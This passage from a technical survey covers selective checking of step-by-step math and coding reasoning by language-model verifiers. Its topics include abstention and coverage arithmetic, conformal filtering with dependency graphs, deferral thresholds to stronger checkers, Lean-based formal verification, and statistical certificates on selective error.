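If the checker abstains on each step independently, the share of solutions with a verdict on every step is the step coverage raised to the power of the number of steps. For 7.7 steps, this gives:

| Step coverage | Solutions checked throughout |
|---|---|
| 96% | 73% |
| 90% | 44% |
| 80% | 18% |
| 60% | 2% |

To check every step in 80% of solutions, the checker would need to cover about 97% of steps. Variation in length slightly increases the share of solutions that are fully checked. With equal numbers of 4-step and 11-step solutions, 80% step coverage would fully check 25% of solutions, compared with 19% if all had 7.5 steps. About 83% of the fully checked solutions would have 4 steps.

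Uncertain steps probably cluster, because a problem that is hard for the judge is likely to produce several of them. Suppose the judge abstains on 60% of steps in the hardest fifth of solutions and on 10% in the rest. Step coverage is still 80%, but 36% of solutions are fully checked, twice as many as if abstentions were independent. That share would be 80% if all the uncertain steps were in one fifth of the solutions, and zero if every solution had at least one uncertain step.

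Step coverage alone is a poor guide to how many solutions a system can accept, so anyone reporting it should also report solution coverage. When unchecked steps cluster in the same solutions, the fully checked solutions are mostly easy ones, and their error rate doesn't measure how the checker performs on hard problems.

### Correct steps that rest on wrong ones

A step can follow correctly from a false statement. After wrongly finding x = −14 in the algebra example, a solver might compute the denominator as 3(−14) − 7 = −49. The arithmetic is right, but the denominator is wrong because the value of x is wrong. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) calls this an accumulation error, and calls a mistake within the step itself a native error.

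A judge that follows Ye and colleagues' prompt and checks only the transition to the new step should confidently report no error in the line about the denominator. If the judge abstained on the previous step, its later verdicts show only that the rest of the solution is correct provided the unchecked step is correct.

PRM800K's labels stop at the first error, so the usual accuracy figures only measure how well a checker judges steps that follow correct ones. In practice, a checker also judges steps after an error, and its accuracy on those could be much better or much worse.

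When a reward model abstains on an early step, most of the solution can lose its support, but not every later step depends on every earlier one. For example, a solution might find p in steps 1 to 3, find q independently in steps 4 to 6, and add them in step 7. If the model abstains on step 2, steps 3 and 7 lose their support, but steps 4 to 6 are unaffected. Identifying the unaffected steps requires a graph of which steps depend on which.

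### Filtering with a dependency graph

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) combines such a graph with conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a chosen success rate. The paper calls an output coherently factual if each claim follows from the problem, accepted facts and the claims kept before it. For example, in a proof that √2 is irrational, "p² is even" needs the earlier claim that p² = 2q² (*Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, 2026).

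The procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4 splits a solution into claims, and GPT-4o lists which claims each one depends on.
2. Each claim gets a risk score, which is high if the claim rarely appears in five alternative solutions to the same problem.
3. For any given threshold, the filter removes claims with a higher risk, and then removes every claim that depends on a removed one.
4. For each labelled solution, the system finds the lowest threshold at which the filtered output contains an error. It then sets a threshold that would have been safe for most of these solutions.

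With 99 labelled solutions and a target of 90%, the final threshold is just below the tenth-lowest value from step 4. A new solution from the same source then has at least a 90% chance of an error-free output. This guarantee requires correct labels for the filtered outputs, but not an accurate graph. A poor graph mainly makes the filter remove more than necessary.

On MATH problems, the method reached 90% while keeping close to 80% of the claims. A filter that did not use the graph missed its targets because it often removed a claim that later ones depended on. Treating the solution as a chain, in which each claim depends on all earlier ones, usually kept fewer claims.

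An error-free output can still be incomplete. At the 90% target, only 64% of error-free outputs contained a correct final answer. Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore asked the model to fill in the gaps. This lowered its error rate from 28% to 10% when the filter used the graph with a 95% target, but only to 26% when the filter ignored the graph. They warn that GPT-4o struggled to draw graphs for long solutions, which are the most likely to contain an unchecked step.

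### Stopping before the first likely error

*Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) moves this check into the generation of the solution. As the graph grows, a small neural network scores the whole partial solution for the risk that it contains an error. The system adds a fixed penalty to this score for every step, stops when the total crosses a threshold, and returns the last version below it. The penalty is large enough that the total rises whenever the solution grows, so later steps can't bring a rejected solution back under the threshold.

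The threshold is calibrated for either of two goals. "No-false" means the output contains no wrong step, and "no-miss" means it contains every correct step. The table shows results with a 90% target for each goal. The last dataset consists of general-knowledge questions.

| Dataset | No-false: success rate | Steps kept | No-miss: success rate | Steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 90.8% | 34.8% | 89.4% | 6.6% |
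| GSM8K | 92.1% | 26.9% | 90.2% | 4.1% |
| General knowledge | 89.9% | 25.3% | 90.0% | 10.3% |

The success rates are close to the target, but excluding wrong steps meant discarding about two thirds to three quarters of all steps. Keeping every correct step meant removing almost nothing, which left about half a wrong step per solution on average. A checker that separated right from wrong steps well could meet both goals by keeping similar sets of steps for each.

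The learned score isn't clearly better than simple rules. On MATH, using the highest risk of any single step did slightly better than the learned score on both success rate (94.2%) and share of steps kept (35.7%). Adding up the risks gave a 99.1% success rate because it kept under 2% of steps, and an empty output contains no errors.

The share of steps kept on MATH is also far below the 80% that Rubin-Toles and colleagues reported for the same target. One possible reason is that stopping at the first crossing loses any sound branch that would have come later. The main comparison leaves out the earlier method, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the method rather than the test.

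Wang and colleagues compare stopping early with pruning afterwards by their effect on final answers when the system rethinks steps it considers risky. With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, stopping early corrected 43% of wrong answers and spoiled 16% of right ones. Pruning afterwards corrected 12% and spoiled 70%. They subtract the second rate from the first and report an average gain of 18.8 points for their method over three models and two datasets. This is not a gain in accuracy, because the two rates apply to different groups of answers. At the Llama rates for stopping early, accuracy would fall if more than about 73% of the original answers had been right.

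### Separate budgets for two kinds of mistake

Researchers can use learning theory to reason about whole solutions directly. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) define a verifier that reads a solution step by step and stops at the first step it rejects. It succeeds only if it stops at the first faulty step or accepts a solution with no faulty steps. How it would judge later steps doesn't matter, just as PRM800K's labels stop at the first faulty step.

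Suppose a learner chooses from a finite set H of possible verifiers, one of which is perfect. It needs at most

(1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

labelled solutions to find a verifier that misjudges no more than a share ε of new ones, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million possible verifiers, an error rate of 5% and a confidence of 99%, that is about 370 solutions. However, the result applies only to new solutions from the same source. If a solver keeps rewriting a rejected step until the verifier accepts it, the guarantee no longer holds.

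Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, address this by letting solutions arrive in any order, even one chosen to mislead the verifier. After each verdict, the verifier learns where the first faulty step really was. They distinguish two kinds of mistake:

- A soundness mistake accepts a faulty step, so the verifier reports the first error too late or not at all.
- A completeness mistake rejects a sound step, so the verifier reports an error too early.

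A verifier that is allowed to make both kinds of mistake can follow the majority of the candidates in H that still fit the evidence. Each mistake eliminates at least half of those candidates, so the verifier makes at most log₂ |H| mistakes. A verifier that must never accept a faulty step may make up to |H| − 1 mistakes.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 possible steps and exactly one is wrong. A verifier that can't make any soundness mistakes has to reject each step until it learns that the step is correct, so it can make up to 999 completeness mistakes. If it is allowed one soundness mistake, it can accept every step until it accepts the wrong one. It then knows which step is wrong and makes no more mistakes.

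*Verify to Amplify* generalises this with the SC-Littlestone dimension, the smallest limit on total mistakes that a deterministic verifier can guarantee if it may make at most k soundness mistakes. The benefit of a larger k varies widely. In some puzzles, a verifier can avoid all soundness mistakes without making more mistakes in total by accepting only moves that are certain to be legal. In other problems, setting k too low by one leads to an unlimited number of completeness mistakes.

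The two kinds of mistake should have separate budgets because their consequences differ when a verifier guides a solver. If the verifier rejects a sound step, the system can ask for another attempt, but if it accepts a faulty one, the system builds the rest of the solution on an error. Balcan and colleagues analyse a system that retries each step until the verifier accepts one, and answers "I don't know" if it runs out of attempts. The bound on its rate of wrong solutions depends only on soundness mistakes (accepting faulty steps), while completeness mistakes (rejecting sound steps) add to the bound on how often it gives no answer.

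Counting an uncertain step as wrong is therefore sensible while the solver can still try again, but harmful when judging a finished solution, because one uncertain step can cause a correct solution to be rejected. Without a verifier, a solver that gets each of eight steps right half the time completes a correct solution in 0.4% of attempts. With a perfect verifier and up to ten tries per step, it succeeds 99% of the time.

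But retrying gives faulty steps more chances to be accepted. If the verifier accepts 5% of wrong steps and all sound ones, about 32% of the finished solutions contain an error. If it also rejects half of the sound steps, the solver makes more attempts and the figure rises to 53%. The bounds account for this by counting mistakes over the whole process, including retries. They also assume that H contains a perfect verifier and that an expert can locate the first error during training. These assumptions are demanding for mathematics written in ordinary language.

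## Sending uncertain steps to a stronger checker

When a checker abstains on a step, the system can send the step to a more reliable checker, such as a larger model, a program, a person or a formal proof system, instead of leaving it unjudged. Because the stronger checker uses more resources, the system has to select which steps to send, usually based on the first checker's score.

### Two thresholds from three costs

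Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, derive the best policy for this decision. A cheap checker gives each response a score w between 0 and 1, where a response can be a single step or a whole solution. The system then accepts the response, rejects it or sends it to a strong checker, whose verdict counts as the truth. There are three costs:

- Every strong check costs 1.
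- Wrong acceptances cost λ₁ times the share of wrong responses that the system accepts unchecked.
- Wrong rejections cost λ₂ times the share of right responses that the system rejects unchecked.

The penalties λ₁ and λ₂ apply to the share of wrong responses accepted and the share of right responses rejected, so the weight of a single mistake depends on how common wrong and right responses are. If a fraction α₀ of responses is wrong and α₁ is right, accepting one wrong response counts as much as λ₁/α₀ strong checks, and rejecting one right response counts as much as λ₂/α₁ strong checks.

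Suppose the score is calibrated, so that responses scored w are right with probability w. The expected cost of accepting is then (λ₁/α₀)(1 − w), and the expected cost of rejecting is (λ₂/α₁)w. Choosing the cheapest option at each score gives two thresholds:

- Accept if w > 1 − α₀/λ₁.
- Reject if w < α₁/λ₂.
- In between, run the strong check.

With 20% of responses wrong, λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 4, a wrong acceptance counts as much as ten strong checks and a wrong rejection as much as five. The system accepts above 0.9 and rejects below 0.2. At a score of 0.6, the expected loss is 4 for accepting, 3 for rejecting and 1 for using the strong checker, so the strong check is the best choice. If both kinds of mistake count as much as five checks, the thresholds are 0.8 and 0.2, the same as in the earlier example of Chow's rule. If both count less than two checks, the middle zone disappears and the strong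 checker is never worth using.

Calibration alone is not enough, as with the PRM that scored every prefix 0.5. Scores also need to be close to 0 or 1 often, a property Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness. If 80% of responses are right and a checker gives every response 0.8, it is calibrated, but every score falls in the middle zone and the system sends every response to the strong checker. Another checker might score four fifths of the responses 0.98 and the rest 0.08. Its scores also average 0.8 and can also be calibrated, but the system never needs the strong checker, and the expected loss per response falls from 1 to 0.24.

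A judge whose probabilities are sharp but poorly calibrated is worse than one whose probabilities are neither sharp nor calibrated. When answering in JSON, GPT-4.1-mini put a probability above 0.999 on almost every verdict. A judge like that would almost never trigger a strong check, however often it was wrong.

### Adjusting the thresholds during use

The formulas need calibrated scores and a known share of wrong responses, and in practice a system may have neither. Kiyani and colleagues therefore propose Selective Strong Verification (SSV), an algorithm that finds the thresholds while the system is running. The user sets two targets: α for the share of wrong responses that the system accepts unchecked, and β for the share of right responses that it rejects unchecked. SSV handles each response as follows:

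1. If the score is between the two thresholds, run the strong check and follow its verdict.
2. If the score is above the upper threshold, accept. With a small probability q, run the strong check anyway and follow that.
3. If the score is below the lower threshold, reject, again with a small chance of a strong check.
4. After every strong check, adjust the thresholds.

When the strong checker finds that a response is wrong, the upper threshold moves. If the response scored above it, the threshold rises by η(1 − α)/q, where η is a step size and q is the spot-check rate. If the response scored in the middle zone, the threshold falls by ηα. With α = 0.05, η = 0.01 and q = 0.1, the rise is 0.095 and the fall is 0.0005. Dividing by q = 0.1 makes one spot check count for ten responses, because on average nine similar ones went unchecked. The rises and falls balance when a share α of the wrong responses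 scores above the threshold. Right responses move the lower threshold in the same way.

The spot checks in steps 2 and 3 are essential. If the weak checker scored nearly everything at 0.99, including many wrong responses, a system without spot checks would accept them all. It would never call the strong checker, so it would get no evidence of the errors and never adjust its thresholds.

SSV's guarantee holds for any sequence of problems and any weak checker, but it is loose. With η = 0.05, q = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula allows an error rate 35 percentage points above the target after 1,000 wrong responses, and 10 points above after 10,000. The guarantee also doesn't limit the number of strong checks, so with a useless weak checker, SSV could meet its targets by sending almost everything to the strong one.

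The targets also differ from the selective error. In the experiments below, GPT-4o-mini got 7.8% of the easiest problems and 52.1% of the hardest wrong. With α = 5%, unchecked wrong answers would make up 0.4% of all responses to the easiest problems and 2.6% of all responses to the hardest.

### Tests on whole answers and on puzzles

Kiyani and colleagues tested SSV on whole solutions to MATH problems and on single moves in a number puzzle, but not on individual steps of mathematical solutions.

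In the math test, GPT-4o-mini wrote the solutions and DeepSeek-Chat scored them. When the system rejected a solution, it tried another until it ran out of attempts. The strong checker, GPT-4o, was given the reference answer and only had to decide whether the solution's answer was equivalent to it. Real users have no reference answer, so their strong checker would make more mistakes.

On the hardest problems, SSV reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, while using the strong checker on everything took 2.8 checks and reached 63.5%. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number of strong checks. Randomly assigning each problem to the cheap or the strong checker would produce the same pattern, so the scores can't have helped much in choosing what to check. The scores were less decisive on these problems, with an average distance from 0.5 of 0.358, compared with 0.467 on the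 easiest problems (the maximum is 0.5).

GPT-4o-mini proposed one digit at a time in a 4 × 4 Sudoku. DeepSeek-Chat scored each move, and the strong checker was a program that knew the solution. The last column below shows the calculated number of puzzles the coin toss would solve with the same number of strong checks.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
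| Strong checker only | 44.2% | 5.32 | – |
| SSV, both targets 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 | 39.3% |
| SSV, both targets 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 | 37.7% |
| SSV, both targets 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 | 36.1% |
| SSV, both targets 30% | 34.5% | 0.68 | 35.0% |
| Cheap checker only | 33.6% | 0 | – |

With both error-rate targets set at 5%, SSV achieved 80% of the strong checker's advantage with 39% of its checks. The actual error rates were 5.4% and 5.3%, much closer to the targets than the guarantee requires. With loose targets, though, SSV did no better than the coin toss.

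Unlike a step in a written solution, a Sudoku move is clearly right or wrong, and a program can check it with very little computation. SSV also uses only the weaker checker's score, so it treats a 0.9 on an easy problem the same as a 0.9 on a hard one. Its error rates are averages, which could hide many mistakes on the hard problems.

### Choosing which mathematical steps to check

*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) uses a PRM as the compute-intensive checker for individual steps. A small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, proposes several possible next steps, and a program discards those that break explicit rules, for instance by using an undefined symbol. A score that takes little compute ranks the rest, and the PRM checks only the top k, where k varies over the course of the solution.

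| Version | PRM calls per problem | Accuracy on 500 MATH problems |
|---|---|---|
| Check every proposed step | 64.0 | 45.0% |
| Discard rule-breaking steps first | 58.0 | 47.6% |
| Also rank steps by estimated distance to the goal, with fixed k | 54.0 | 51.8% |
| Full system | 44.8 | 55.2% |

Beam search, the best standard method in the comparison, reached 51.8% with 64 calls. Qu reports a 44% saving in the abstract, but 44.8 calls are 30% fewer than 64.

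It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from directing checks to uncertain steps. The last row varies k but also adds a second learned score to the ranking, and no test isolates either change. The rule for k also seems to contradict its explanation. Assuming a positive coefficient, the number of checks increases as the candidates' scores spread out, but according to the explanation, more checks are valuable when candidates are close together. Under the formula, candidates scoring 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 would get fewer checks than candidates scoring 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, although the first choice is harder.

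Liu and He (2026), in *ConfSpec*, use a clearer rule. Their goal is to speed up a large reasoning model by letting a small one write most of the steps:

1. The small model writes five steps ahead.
2. The large model writes its own version of each of these steps, all in parallel.
3. The small model decides whether the two versions of each step are equivalent. Its verdict stands if it assigns that verdict a probability of at least 0.9.
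4. If the probability is lower, the large model makes the comparison.

The system keeps the small model's steps up to the first mismatch. If the first step fails, the large model writes it.

ConfSpec tests whether a step agrees with the large model's version, not whether it is correct. If both models wrote x = −14 at step 5 of the algebra example, the error would pass. At best, ConfSpec is therefore roughly as accurate as the large model, and Liu and He measure success by how little accuracy it loses in comparison. The table shows averages over five benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model assisting a 32-billion-parameter model.

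| Who compares the steps | Average accuracy | Accuracy on AIME 2024 | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model always | 60.9% | 35.9% | 2.17× |
| Small model if confidence is at least 0.80 | 72.6% | 49.4% | 1.83× |
| Small model if confidence is at least 0.90 | 81.5% | 68.8% | 1.68× |
| Small model if confidence is at least 0.95 | 81.7% | 68.5% | 1.56× |
| Large model always | 81.8% | 68.8% | 1.42× |

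The large model alone scored 82.0%. Deferring steps below a threshold of 0.9 kept nearly all of that accuracy, while a threshold of 0.8 lost nine points on average and nineteen on AIME. A threshold that works for one pair of models could easily be too low for another, so it needs testing for each pair.

The evidence that the small model's confidence is reliable is less convincing than these end results. For a second pair of models, from the Qwen3 family, Liu and He report that the small model's verdicts matched the large model's in 71% of all cases. They also report that the small model was confident in 85% of cases and that its verdicts matched in 87% of those. These figures can't all describe the same verdicts, because the confident matches alone would make up 74% of all cases (87% of 85%), which is more than the 71% reported overall.

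Deferred cases are also harder than average, so a fallback that works well in general may do badly on them. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives an example with models that solve problems instead of checking steps. It passes each MATH problem along a chain of models until one of them answers. After four models, 88.5% of the answers were right, 6.9% were wrong, and 4.6% of the problems had no answer. A fifth model then attempted the remaining problems. It had been trained without any penalty for wrong answers, which made it more likely to guess than the others but not a stronger solver. The final totals were 90.0% right and 10.0% wrong, so the fifth model was right on only about a third of the problems it received.

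### Selective checking in coding agents

A coding agent works on a programming task in steps, such as reading files, editing code and running tests. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy et al., 2026) used 500 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, to compare ways of choosing which steps to check. To check a step, the agent, MiniMax-M2.7, generated five alternative actions and chose among them itself.

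| Steps checked | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| All | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Steps that fix the code | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| Closing steps of the task | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

Checking 4% of steps did better than checking 21% at fixed intervals, but by only eight tasks. Each way of checking had a single run, and the agent's results without checking had a standard deviation of 1.4 points over three runs, so the difference may well be due to chance. The choice of steps also depended on the phase of the task, as labelled by another model, rather than on uncertainty. The costs in the table leave that model out.

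Zou and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to decide when to check. It scores each action the agent proposes. If the score is below a threshold, the system searches for alternatives, and the same small model ranks them. With MiniMax-M2.7, this raised the share of solved tasks from 75.5% to 77.2% while checking 3.4% of steps, at 1.09 times the original cost. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose actions were not in the training data, the share rose from 72.6% to 74.3% at 1.13 times the cost. Both agents improved, but the gains are modest relative to the standard deviations between runs, which were 0.5 to 1.4 points. The cost figures exclude the cost of running the small model.

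More checking sometimes made the results worse. On a subset of 202 harder-to-predict tasks, one version of the small model solved 68.5% without checks, 72.3% when it checked about one step in 200, and 67.2% when it checked every step. Zou and colleagues suggest that the model learned to compare very different actions, but the alternatives in use often differ only slightly. An unreliable checker can replace a good action with a bad one, so skipping a check may improve results as well as save money.

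In a test closer to deferral, run on the same subset, the small model decided when to check and the much larger MiniMax-M2.7 chose the action. This solved 73.3% of tasks, compared with 72.0% when the small model did both. Again, the difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

### Formal proof as the stronger checker

Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. If a system can translate a reasoning step into Lean and prove it, a language model doesn't need to judge the proof itself.

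Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, apply this to single steps. GPT-4o writes a Lean statement that would justify the step, given the problem and the earlier steps. A specialised model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, then makes up to 16 attempts to prove it. There are four possible outcomes:

- The step needs no verification, for example because it only repeats or summarises something.
- The translation into Lean fails.
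- The translation succeeds and the prover finds a proof.
- The translation succeeds but the prover finds no proof.

In a test on 43,652 steps, Safe found proofs for 57%. Another 13% had a valid Lean statement but no proof, and the remaining 29% either needed no verification or had no valid statement. (The paper puts the share with valid statements at 72.2%, but its own counts give 70.6%.)

Only the proof is strong evidence about the step. Translation can fail because Lean is awkward for some geometry and combinatorics, or because the translating model makes a syntax error. The prover can fail because the statement is too hard to prove in 16 attempts, or because the translating model turned a correct step into a false statement. None of these failures means the step is wrong, so a selective checker should treat them as reasons to abstain.

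Step 5 in the algebra example amounts to the claim that if 5x = 6x − 14, then x = −14. The claim is false, so the prover finds no proof, but it would also find none for a true statement that was too hard for it. A proof that x is not −14 when 5x = 6x − 14 would show that the step is wrong, but Safe doesn't look for such disproofs.

Its results confirm that a missing proof is weak evidence of an error. Solutions with a correct final answer supplied 56.7% of the proved steps and 40.4% of the steps whose proof failed. If a failed proof reliably indicated an error, the second figure should be far lower, because few solutions reach a correct answer after a mistake.

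Liu and colleagues therefore don't reject solutions with unproved steps. They train a small neural network to turn the sequence of outcomes into a score, which they combine with a score from the Math-Shepherd PRM to choose the best of five solutions. On MATH-500, this was 0.6 to 2.7 percentage points more accurate than Math-Shepherd alone, depending on the solver. Part of the gain could come simply from combining two scores. But when they paired PRMs with ordinary reward models for whole solutions, the best pair for each solver was 0.4 to 2.3 points less accurate than Safe, so the formal outcomes seem to contribute to the gain.

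The check takes a lot of computation, averaging about seven proof attempts per step, and Safe runs it on every step it can translate. Sending only the uncertain steps to Lean would reduce the computation, but the two-threshold policy changes when the checker often returns no verdict. Suppose a strong check gives a correct verdict with probability r and otherwise gives none, so the system must accept or reject the step on the initial score alone. If each strong check adds a loss of 1 and the better of those two options has an expected loss of m, then running the strong check first has an expected loss of 1 + (1 − r)m. That is less than m only if m is greater than 1/r.

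With r = 0.57, the middle zone in the earlier example shrinks from 0.2–0.9 to about 0.35–0.83. It would shrink further if, as seems likely, the steps that get uncertain scores from the weaker checker are also harder to translate and prove.

### When most answers have no proof

*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) builds abstention into a Lean checker for whole answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct writes 32 solutions to a problem, and the system groups them by final answer. It translates the four most common answers into Lean and tries to prove them. If it doesn't find a proof for an answer, it treats that answer as unresolved rather than wrong.

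The system then measures what share of the 32 solutions ends in a proved answer. Suppose 20 solutions give the answer 14, eight give 7 and four give 2, and Lean proves only the 2. The proved share is 12.5%, and 14, a much more common answer, remains unresolved. Accepting 2 because only it has a proof would be risky, so the system abstains.

On 378 problems from MATH-500, the proved answer was correct 96% of the time when the proved share was at least 75%, and 20% of the time when it was below 25%, though the second figure comes from only about ten problems. A high proved share also usually means that most solutions agree on the answer, which is itself evidence that the answer is correct, so the difference in accuracy doesn't isolate the value of the proof.

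With a general coding model as the translator, Lean proved at least one answer for only 28% of problems. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a model specialised in formal proofs, raised this to 79%. The system could then accept about 48% of problems, with 98% of the accepted answers correct, using thresholds that carry a statistical guarantee. A simpler baseline that abstained based on confidence alone, without Lean, accepted 89% of problems and was right on 96.9% of them. Lean therefore raised accuracy by about one percentage point but cut coverage by nearly half, and the baseline might match that accuracy if it also accepted only half of the problems.

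### Whether the proof is about the right statement

Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from the assumptions in the formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original step. In one example from *Safe*, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount. The Lean statement assumes that the sale price is 0.4 times the original price, and Lean proves that the original price was $36. A solver that misreads "60% off" as "60% of" gets $24, and if the translator makes the same mistake and writes 0.6, Lean will prove that wrong answer.

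Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether their Lean statements matched the original steps, and it rated 80.9% of the matches as good and 18.6% as poor. These ratings rely on the kind of language-model judgement that formal proof was meant to replace.

Bourigault and colleagues had a person read a sample of proved statements and estimated that only about 43% were faithful to the problem. For a problem whose answer is 129, one statement was that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129, which is true regardless of the problem. Nearly a quarter of the proved statements merely equated something with itself. The estimate is rough because it comes from 45 examples and one reader, with only six examples for each of the two most common kinds of statement. It also concerns whole answers, which are easier to replace with an empty statement than a step with explicit premises, so the share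 of faithful statements could be much higher for steps.

A step's premises may include an earlier mistake. If a translator turns both step 4 and step 5 of the algebra solution into assumptions, the statement contains 5x = 6x − 14 and x = −14, which contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean could prove that x = 3. A system can catch some of these cases by having the prover try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone. If the prover succeeds, the proof of the step is worthless and at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

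## Statistical guarantees for what the checker accepts

AUROC measures how well a score ranks right verdicts above wrong ones. It doesn't give the threshold needed to use the score as a filter, or the selective error, which is the fraction of verdicts above that threshold that are wrong. Suppose a threshold lets through 70% of right verdicts and 20% of wrong ones. If 10% of all verdicts are wrong, the selective error is 3%. If half are wrong, it is 22%, even though the AUROC is the same.

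Counting the errors above the threshold in a labelled sample isn't quite enough to bound the true error rate, because the sample may contain unusually few errors by chance. Three errors among 50 accepted cases give an observed rate of 6%, but a true rate of 13% would still produce three or fewer errors almost one time in ten.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is an acceptance threshold with a statistical bound on its selective error. The user chooses a target error α and a failure probability δ. If both are 10%, the procedure must return a threshold with a true selective error of 10% or less for at least 90% of the calibration sets the user might have drawn. If the procedure finds no suitable threshold, it accepts nothing, which counts as a success because an empty set contains no errors.

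The standard procedure uses the Clopper–Pearson limit, a bound on an error rate that dates from 1934. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, applies it as follows:

1. Train the score and freeze it. Then label a new set of cases, the calibration set, and sort them by score.
2. Fix up to 20 candidate sizes for the accepted set in advance.
3. For each size k, use the k-th highest score as the threshold and count the errors e among the k − 1 cases above it.
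4. Compute the Clopper–Pearson limit. This is the error rate at which k − 1 independent cases would contain e or fewer errors with a probability of only δ/20.
5. Choose the largest size whose limit is at most α, and accept new cases that score above its threshold. If no size passes, accept nothing.

A Bonferroni correction divides δ by 20 to account for trying 20 thresholds. With δ = 10%, each limit has at most a 0.5% chance of being below the true error rate, so the chance that any of the 20 is too low is at most 10%.

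The count leaves out the k-th case because that case sets the threshold. The cases above it then behave like independent draws from everything that scores higher, as the calculation in step 4 requires. The score doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated, because a poor score only makes the procedure accept less. But the calibration cases must be independent of each other and come from the same source as the new ones.

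### How many labelled cases it takes

If the cases above the threshold contain no errors, the limit has a simple formula. With an error rate of 10%, m independent cases are all correct with probability 0.9ᵐ. For a 10% target and a 10% failure probability, this has to be at most 0.1/20 = 0.005, so

m ≥ ln 0.005 / ln 0.9 = 50.3

For a 10% error target, the procedure therefore needs at least 51 calibration cases above the threshold, all error-free. If one of the accepted cases is wrong, it needs 72, and if two are wrong, it needs 90. If 5% are wrong, it needs about 195. Stricter targets raise the error-free minimum to 104 cases for a 5% target and 528 for a 1% target. If a single threshold is fixed in advance, 22 error-free cases are enough for the 10% target.

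These numbers count only accepted cases, so the whole calibration set has to be larger. Qwen3-8B, one of the models Balaji tested, got about 9% of its problems wrong. Using that error rate as the target requires at least 58 accepted cases with no errors, but the calibration set had only 74 problems, about seven of them with wrong answers. To meet the minimum, all seven would have had to be among the 16 lowest-scoring problems.

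### A test with small calibration sets

Balaji tested certificates on seven open models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, using about 37,000 solutions to grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. A program graded each solution by its final answer. Automatic grading made labels plentiful, but the study used only 67 to 158 calibration problems per model to imitate tasks in which an expert has to label every case. Because solutions to the same problem aren't independent, each calibration set contained one solution per problem. Balaji repeated each test 1,000 times with different splits of the data.

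Five signals served as scores, each a small classifier trained to predict whether the answer was correct:

- Confidence uses the probabilities that the model assigned to its own tokens.
- The surface signal uses sentence embeddings of the written steps.
- The logit lens and the J-lens translate the model's internal activations into words, in two different ways, and track how these words change from step to step.
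- The probe uses the internal activations directly.

The main results cover 21 combinations of model and signal, with confidence, the J-lens and the probe as the signals. When the target was the model's own error rate, accepting every solution would meet the target by definition, yet the procedure issued certificates in only 33% of runs, and average coverage was 21%. When the target was three quarters of that rate, it issued certificates in 10% of runs, and average coverage was 5%. With a fixed target of 5%, coverage was below 0.1% for every signal, as expected when a certificate requires at least 104 error-free cases.

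Coverage averaged 5% because the procedure accepted nothing in most runs and a large share of solutions in the others. The stricter target, three quarters of the model's error rate, is still loose for the weakest model. It got about two thirds of its problems wrong, so its target is close to 50%.

The probe was clearly the best signal. At the stricter target, it covered about three times as many solutions as confidence did, and for Qwen3.5-4B it reached 39% coverage with a target of 12%. Coverage depended more on the signal's AUROC than on the model's accuracy. AUROC therefore helps predict how much a certificate will accept, though it doesn't measure how many of the accepted cases are wrong.

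### Certificates that are valid but wrong

Someone who uses a certificate only ever acts on one that the procedure has issued. The guarantee, however, covers all calibration sets, including those that lead to no certificate. Balaji calls the resulting problem "validity by abstention". If a procedure issues a certificate with probability P, then

probability that an issued certificate is wrong ≤ δ / P

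With δ = 10%, up to one in five issued certificates can be wrong if P = 50%, and all of them can be wrong if P is 10% or less. For example, a procedure could ignore the data, accept everything 10% of the time and accept nothing otherwise. It would satisfy the guarantee because it fails at most 10% of the time, but its certificates would be worthless. P was 10% or less in 15 of the 21 combinations at the stricter target.

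Real test sets are too small to show whether a certificate is wrong, so Balaji simulated scores with a known error rate, drawing 20,000 calibration sets for each setting. All rows below use δ = 10%.

| Base error | AUROC | Calibration cases | Target | Certificate issued | Wrong, of all draws | Wrong, of issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.82 | 154 | 12% | 56% | 0.14% | 0.3% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 12% | 11% | 0.18% | 1.6% |
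| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 8% | 0.5% | 0.26% | 52% |
| 22% | 0.76 | 78 | 11% | 0.4% | 0.25% | 69% |

The guarantee held by a wide margin in every row, but 69% of the certificates issued in the last row were wrong. This is because of the minimum size, since an 11% target requires 46 error-free cases, or 59% of the 78 calibration cases. In this simulation, the best-scoring 59% of all cases have an error rate of about 11%, so almost any threshold that accepts enough cases to pass has a true error rate above the target. Such a threshold passes only when the calibration set happens to contain unusually few errors.

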